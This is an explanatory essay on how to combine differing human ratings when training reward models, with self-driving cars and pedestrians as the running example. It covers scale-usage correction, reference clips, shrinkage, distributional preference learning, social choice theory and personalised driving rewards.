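Researchers still have good reasons to standardise scores. In *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026), participants in Japan, Argentina and Italy each gave 36 ratings from 1 to 5. The Japanese group averaged 2.70 and the other two just under 2. The Japanese participants used the ends of the scale for 26% of their ratings, against 48% in each of the other groups. The researchers attributed this to differences in how the groups use rating scales, and refitted their model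 on standardised scores. This is sensible for finding out which sounds people match with which tastes, but it would hide a real difference if the Japanese listeners heard a closer match throughout.

When each person gives only a few ratings, correcting for differences in how people use the scale can do more harm than the differences themselves. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, quote a programme chair of a 2012 machine-learning conference who tried normalising reviewers' scores and generally found it significantly harmful.

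### Fitting each person's use of the scale

Instead of rescaling the ratings afterwards, a statistician can fit a threshold model that estimates how each person turns inner judgements into ratings. Rossi, Gilula and Allenby (2001), in *Overcoming scale usage heterogeneity*, built such a model for customer surveys, in which some people use only the middle of the scale and others only one end. The documentation for *rscaleUsage*, software that Rossi wrote with Rob McCulloch, gives the formula, which comes to this for person i and question j:

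$$y_{ij} = \mu_j + \tau_i + \sigma_i z_{ij}, \qquad \text{rating} = d \ \text{ when } \ c_{d-1} \le y_{ij} \le c_d$$

Here y is the inner judgement, μ is the group's average judgement on the question, τ is the person's shift up or down, σ is the person's spread, and z is random variation. The cut-points c are the same for everyone, but raising someone's τ is equivalent to lowering all their cut-points. The model also assumes that the shifts and the logarithms of the spreads follow bell curves across people, so the whole group's answers help steady the estimates for each person.

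The data came from 1,811 customers who answered ten questions about Yellow Pages advertising on a ten-point scale, according to R Project's *Customer Satisfaction Data*. The correction changed the correlations between answers a great deal. It also made the ratings more closely related to what the customers bought, and few attempts to correct ratings have such a check from outside the ratings.

For the three pedestrians, the model would probably favour the fast car even more than equal spreads do. If A's σ is three times B's and C's, the model treats A's distance from the group as mostly noise and gives A's scores a ninth of the weight. If the ratings are taken as the judgements themselves, the slow car scores −0.79 and the fast car 0.79. Three scores per person are far too few to estimate σ, though, and the software's documentation warns against using it on surveys with few questions.

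*Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* sets class boundaries to match the rater's own class counts. Another option is to fit these boundaries separately for each rater while training one shared reward model. Rater A's scores of −3, 0 and 3 and rater B's scores of −1, 0 and 1 each put one car in each of three classes, so A's 3 and B's 1 are treated as the same rating. With the formula and the consistency setting k = 30 from the earlier example, the total loss is about 45 if the reward model ranks the fast car highest and 90 if it ranks the slow car highest, so training would favour ranking the fast car highest.

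Unlike subtracting each person's baseline, fitting each person's own boundaries between ratings can separate strictness from having encountered worse cars. The boundaries are set on the reward model's predicted returns, so if the model predicts low returns for those cars, the method need not treat the person's low ratings as a sign of strictness. This works only if the reward model is roughly right and different people have rated similar behaviour.

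### Keeping only the order

A developer who distrusts the numbers can throw them away and count only who prefers which car. One way is to take each car's average share of the votes in comparisons with the other cars:

$$\text{score}(d) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{e \ne d} P(d \text{ preferred to } e)$$

Here n is the number of cars. The slow car gets one vote in three against each rival, so it scores 33%, while the medium car scores 50% and the fast car 67%. The method assumes only that a person who scores one car higher than another thinks it is better. But it ignores how strong the preference is, so A's three-point objection to the fast car counts as one vote, and would still count as one if the car had nearly killed A.

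Order also gives no help when each person has rated only one drive, since there is then nothing to compare. Wang and Shah asked whether the numbers can still say anything in that case if nobody knows how each rater uses the scale. Their answer is yes, by a narrow margin. They assume that:

- each drive has one true value, and no two drives have the same value
- each rater turns true values into scores by their own rule, which can be anything so long as a better drive always gets a higher score
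- chance decides who rates which drive

Suppose a strict rater would give the better of two drives a 2 and the worse one a 1, while a lenient rater would give them a 6 and a 4. Each rater scores one drive, and which rater gets which drive is random. Choosing the drive with the higher score always picks the one the lenient rater scored, so it is right half the time, the same as a coin flip. Wang and Shah prove that no deterministic rule can beat a coin flip for every possible pair of raters.

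A rule that includes some chance can. It picks the drive with the higher score, but with a probability that grows with the gap between the two scores:

$$P(\text{pick the higher score}) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{|y_1 - y_2|}{1 + |y_1 - y_2|}\right)$$

| Who rates the better drive | Its score | Score of the worse drive | Chance of picking the better drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lenient rater | 6 | 1 | 11/12 |
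| The strict rater | 2 | 4 | 1/6 |

On average, the rule picks the better drive with probability 13/24, or 54%. This is above 50% because the gap between the scores is 5 points when the lenient rater gets the better drive and 2 points otherwise. The rule beats 50% for any two raters who fit the assumptions, since each would give the better drive a higher score.

Wang and Shah extend this to larger groups. When separate groups rate two drives, comparing the groups' means or medians is not guaranteed to beat a coin flip at picking the better drive, however many raters there are. It always beats a coin flip to pair raters across the two groups, apply the random rule to each pair and take a majority vote. When each rater scores two out of many drives, a similar method recovers the full ranking more often than any method that uses only which drive each rater scored higher, provided that all true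 rankings are equally likely before any scores are seen.

These results refute the common belief that only the order of a set of scores can be trusted, but they offer little practical help. In a simulation where both raters were perfectly calibrated, the random rule made only about a quarter fewer errors than a coin flip, while trusting the higher score would have produced none. The rule also needs scores that always rise with quality, but on a seven-point scale two different drives often get the same score.

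The assumption that each drive has one true value is the more serious limit. A ranks the slow car first and B ranks it last, which could not happen if both people's scores rose with the same true value, however strangely they used the scale. Wang and Shah's theorems therefore do not apply to the three pedestrians, who disagree about the cars themselves.

### Reference clips

A developer can learn how A uses numbers by having everyone rate the same few recordings. Say these show a gentle stop and a near miss, and the developer gives them the fixed values 1 and −1. The developer then fits a line for each person from the fixed values r to that person's scores, and reverses it:

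$$s_i = a_i + b_i\, r \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{adjusted score} = \frac{s_i - a_i}{b_i}$$

Suppose A gives the clips 3 and −3, while B and C give them 1 and −1. Then A's b is 3 and theirs is 1, so A's scores for the cars become 1, 0 and −1, and the fast car wins. If all three people instead give the clips 3 and −3, they use numbers in the same way, and the slow car keeps its lead. Reference clips can therefore show whether A has stronger preferences or just uses larger numbers, which the cars' scores alone can't show, if everyone experiences the clips alike. The clips also suit experiments in which people control a pedestrian, because every participant can watch the same recordings before and after their own encounters.

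Each person's line is uncertain when it rests on only a few clips. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests showing people clear cases more than once, to measure how much a careful rater's answers vary. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains chatbots on people's judgements.) The paper treats two ratings of the same case as consistent if they differ by up to 15 points on a 100-point scale, and as inconsistent if they differ by more than 30. If A gives the same near miss −3 one time and −1 the next, the developer should hesitate to divide A's scores by 3.

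Shrinkage makes that hesitation exact by moving each person's estimate part of the way towards the group's. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applies it to the slope b:

$$b_i^{\text{shrunk}} = \omega_i\, b_i + (1 - \omega_i)\, b_{\text{group}}, \qquad \omega_i = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V_i}$$

In this formula, τ² is how much slopes really vary between people, and V is the uncertainty in this person's slope. If most people's slope is 1, A's estimated slope is 3, and V equals τ², then ω is 0.5 and the developer divides A's scores by 2. The fast car then wins by only 0.17 to −0.17. If A had rated so few reference clips that ω fell below 0.25, the slow car would win. The choice of car thus depends on how many reference clips A rated.

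Raj tested the method on chatbot answers that 1,394 people had scored from 0 to 100. Instead of reference clips he used a shared reward model, and he measured how well each person's fitted line predicted their other scores:

| Correction | Typical error in points |
|---|---|
| None | 27.13 |
| The same line for everyone | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each person | 23.73 |
| Separate lines, shrunk towards the group | 23.33 |

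The improvement is solid but modest. Even the best method is still off by 23 points, so most of the error comes from something other than how people shift and stretch the scale. Part of the gain remained when Raj scrambled the reward model's predictions, which suggests that part came from learning each person's average score.

Using a shared reward model in place of reference clips can hide disagreement between people. If the model gives the slow, medium and fast cars −1, 0 and 1, the line that best fits A's scores has a slope of −3. Using that line to convert A's scores back to the model's scale gives −1, 0 and 1, so A seems to agree with B and C even though A scored the slow car highest. Raj uses the lines only to predict scores, and after shrinkage just one of his 1,394 raters had a negative slope. But a crowd judging the speed of cars may be more divided than one judging chatbots.

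The evidence that correcting for age or gender can replace these personal estimates is weak. Raj compared his fitted lines with six facts about each rater and found only one reliable link, between gender and generosity, which explained 1.8% of the variation. Kaiser and Lepinteur likewise found that uneven scale use is mostly personal and that background predicts little of it. But Benjamin and colleagues found differences between demographic groups, so a group correction may be better than none when people have given too few ratings for a personal one.

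### Training raters to a common rubric

Raters can also agree on the scale before they start. In *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (2025), graduate students scored insights drawn from charts. They first worked through a practice set together and discussed how each of them interpreted the rubric. If someone's later answers contradicted each other, the researchers asked that person to redo the sequence.

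The method assumes that the rubric covers everything that matters. Under deductions like Waymo's, if the slow car brakes needlessly and the fast one comes too close, every trained rater gives the slow car 9, the medium car 10 and the fast car 8, so the medium car wins even though it was nobody's favourite. Raters who follow a rubric well will agree with each other, but their agreement is evidence that they understood the rubric and only weak evidence of how A felt in front of the fast car.

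### When raters want opposite things

All these corrections look for a shared judgement behind different numbers. Sometimes there isn't one. Imagine that half the pedestrians at a crossing want an approaching car to stop for them, and the other half want it to drive on so that they can cross behind it. Both groups hate a car that crawls forward:

| | Stops | Crawls | Drives on |
|---|---|---|---|
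| Group 1 | 3 | −2 | −1 |
| Group 2 | −1 | −2 | 3 |
| Average | 1 | −2 | 1 |

Averaging the speeds that the two groups want would make the car crawl. Averaging their scores avoids this, but stopping and driving on then tie if the groups are the same size, and even a slight majority decides what the car learns. With 51 people in group 1 and 49 in group 2, stopping averages 1.04 and driving on averages 0.96, so the car always stops. Group 2 rates this −1 at every crossing, although it has only two fewer people than group 1.

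*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences people's feedback but is missing from the reward model's input, commonly the identity of the person giving the rating. In its example, a chatbot advises American school pupils on university admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and prefer not to hear about the Pell Grant, which helps poorer students pay, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Poorer users then lose advice they badly need, for only a small gain in convenience to richer users.

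Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the outcome depends on the kind of feedback. A model fitted to numerical scores by least squares, without being told who gave each score, learns the average score across people. A model fitted to pairwise preferences in the standard way ranks options by the average share of votes they win against the others, a voting rule known as the Borda count. For A, B and C, training on their ratings produces the slow car, while training on their preferences produces the fast one. The two methods give the same ranking when disagreement between people amounts to random noise with the same pattern for every option. In general, though, no amount of comparison data is enough to recover the average.

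People can influence the result by misreporting their views, whether the method averages ratings or combines preferences. If B wants the fast car to win and rates the three cars −3, 0 and 3 instead of −1, 0 and 1, the slow car's average falls from 0.33 to −0.33 and the fast car wins. Rescaling each person's ratings to the same spread would prevent this, since B's rescaled scores would be the same in both cases. With preferences, voters can gain under the Borda count by misstating their order.

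A common way to combine ratings is to give each rater a number for how reliably they choose the option they value more. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics, warns that ignoring differences between raters can bias the learned reward. It describes this method as useful but limited, because it represents each person with a single number that stays the same in every situation. The number can separate careful raters from careless ones, but it doesn't capture disagreement between careful raters who value different things.

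Siththaranjan and colleagues instead have the model predict a range of scores for each option. They tested this on chatbot data in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Differences between the answers explained 89% and 77% of the variation in value when the models were trained on one kind of judgement, but only 53% when they were trained on both, which revealed that the data mixed two standards. They then scored each answer cautiously, using the bottom 1% of its predicted range. On prompts written to trick a chatbot into harm, an ordinary model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time, compared with 13% for the best cautious model. Accuracy on helpfulness was only slightly lower for the cautious model, at 66% rather than 68%.

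For driving, the same approach would train the car on the lowest scores a drive is likely to get. In the three-rater table, the lowest scores are −1 for the slow car, 0 for the medium car and −3 for the fast car, so the medium car ranks highest. This protects people whose low scores would be lost in an average. But a rater who scores everything −3 has a large influence on the result, so this approach needs reference clips as much as averaging does.

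### Comparing strength of feeling

Economists have argued about A, B and C in other forms since the 1950s. Kenneth Arrow thought that comparing the strength of two people's feelings was meaningless, so he worked only with rankings. He proved that with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking and meet three modest conditions. First, if everyone prefers one option to another, the group must too. Second, the group's choice between two options must depend only on how people rank those two. Third, no one person may always decide. The Borda count fails the second condition, and so does equalising spread, as the three crash drives showed.

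John Harsanyi assumed that each person and the group as a whole choose consistently between gambles, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever everyone in it is. It follows that the group's value for an option must be a weighted sum of the individuals' values. This is the best argument for averaging, but the theorem doesn't determine the weights. To set them, Harsanyi proposed imagining an equal chance of being each person, with that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. A developer using this method would have to judge, for example, whether it is worse to be person A in front of a fast car or person B in front of a slow one.

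Amartya Sen showed that adding numbers for strength of feeling does not escape Arrow's result unless the numbers can be compared between people. But he also pointed out that a rough comparison can be enough. Let one point from A be worth λ points from B or C. The slow car's total is then 3λ − 2 and the fast car's is the reverse, 2 − 3λ, so the slow car wins whenever λ is above 2/3. The methods that keep the numbers differ in the λ they imply:

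| Method | Worth of a point from A | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Raw average, or subtracting baselines | 1 | Slow |
| Dividing A's scores by 2 after shrinkage | 1/2 | Fast |
| Equalising spread | 1/3 | Fast |
| Rossi and colleagues' model, with A's spread three times as large | 1/9 | Fast |

A developer who is confident that a point from A is worth at least 0.8 of a point from B can therefore choose the slow car without knowing λ exactly. If the developer is confident only that λ is between a third and 1, the ratings are not enough to make the choice.

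### A frail pedestrian

Now suppose that A is 85 and walks at 0.7 metres per second, half the speed of B and C. The road is 7 metres wide, and the fast car is 80 metres away, travelling at 10 metres per second, when they step off the kerb. B and C cross in 5 seconds. The car arrives after 8 seconds, when A still has 1.4 metres to go. Her rating of −3 accurately reflects a danger that B and C don't face.

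Most of the corrections distort the ratings of someone who can't jump clear of a car. Equalising the spread of people's ratings cuts her objection to a third of its size. If every car is dangerous for her and she rates three of them −1, −2 and −3, subtracting her average gives 1, 0 and −1, so the slow car seems safe. Reference clips, which everyone rates so that their use of the scale can be compared, can also mislead. A near miss is more dangerous for her, but the method would treat her stronger reaction as a difference in how she uses the scale. Questions unrelated to safety, such as Benjamin and colleagues' question about how dark a circle is, would show whether she uses numbers like everyone else.

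Raw averaging leaves rater A's −3 unchanged, but the result depends on how many people like her take part. If the other raters all score like B and C, the slow car wins only when more than a quarter of the raters score like A. The Warwick participants were all students. The researchers collected no information on protected characteristics, which in British law include age and disability, so nobody can check whether any low scores came from people at greater risk.

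When people rate the same behaviour differently because they walk at different speeds, adding the pedestrian's walking speed to the reward model's input is better than averaging their ratings. The model can then learn that a car should wait for slow walkers but may keep moving for quick ones, so each person's ratings apply to situations like their own. Developers can also test whether cars endanger slow walkers without collecting more ratings, by simulating a slow pedestrian in front of each car and counting the near misses.

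This works for traits that the car's sensors can detect, but a pedestrian who is partly deaf, or who was once hit by a car, may look like anyone else. Someone who walks quickly but is badly frightened is a harder case, because her fear would not show up as near misses in the simulator. Whether the car should slow down for her anyway is a moral question that simulation can't settle.

### A separate reward for each person

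If each person had their own reward function, ratings from different people would not need to be combined. Rater A would get a slow car, and raters B and C a fast one. Kharyal and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each rater. They found that people often gave different ratings to clips that earned similar returns under the task's own reward, which suggests that people were judging something besides the task, or judging the task inconsistently.

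Recent driving research personalises cars by other means. For *Drive My Way* (2026), Wang, Jiang and colleagues recruited 30 drivers, who each filled in a questionnaire and drove 20 scenarios in CARLA with a steering wheel and pedals. A network learned to match each questionnaire to that person's driving and turned it into a numerical profile, which the planner receives along with the camera images. In the first stage of personal training, the reward is how closely the car's actions resemble the driver's own. A later stage responds to requests such as "I'm in a rush" with a weighted sum:

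$$R = w_s R_{\text{safety}} + w_e R_{\text{efficiency}} + w_c R_{\text{comfort}}$$

A language model suggests the weights w from the request and a description of the scene. The researchers report that people in their user studies could recognise each driver's style in the car's driving.

*Drive As You Like* (Fan, Luo and colleagues, 2025) offers base, aggressive, conservative and comfortable driving styles. A language model matches the passenger's request to one of them, and the best of three models tested chose the intended style for 97.6% of 1,000 requests. The reward for each specialised style is defined by hand-set weights on speed, acceleration, jerk and following distance. Across 2,000 recorded scenes, the aggressive style produced faster driving and the comfortable style produced the least jerk, as intended. *Driving Like Yourself* (2026) fits a reward model to a person's own trajectories.

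None of these systems learns from ratings. Two of them assume that the way people drive shows how they want the car to drive, but *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) points out that nobody has confirmed this. Researchers usually check how well the car imitates its driver, without asking afterwards whether the driver likes the result. The paper's own system adjusts the car's speed at particular places when the driver intervenes. Ratings could provide the missing evidence, since passengers can score each ride, and with shrinkage the estimate of a new passenger's reward can start from the group's average.

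Personal rewards are harder to use for pedestrians. A car meets a stranger for a few seconds, without a profile or past ratings, and may meet several pedestrians at once, so their ratings still have to be combined into one reward. Personal rewards for passengers can even work against pedestrians. In Wang and colleagues' system, the passenger's request also determines how many seconds from a collision count as safe, and pedestrians have no say in it.
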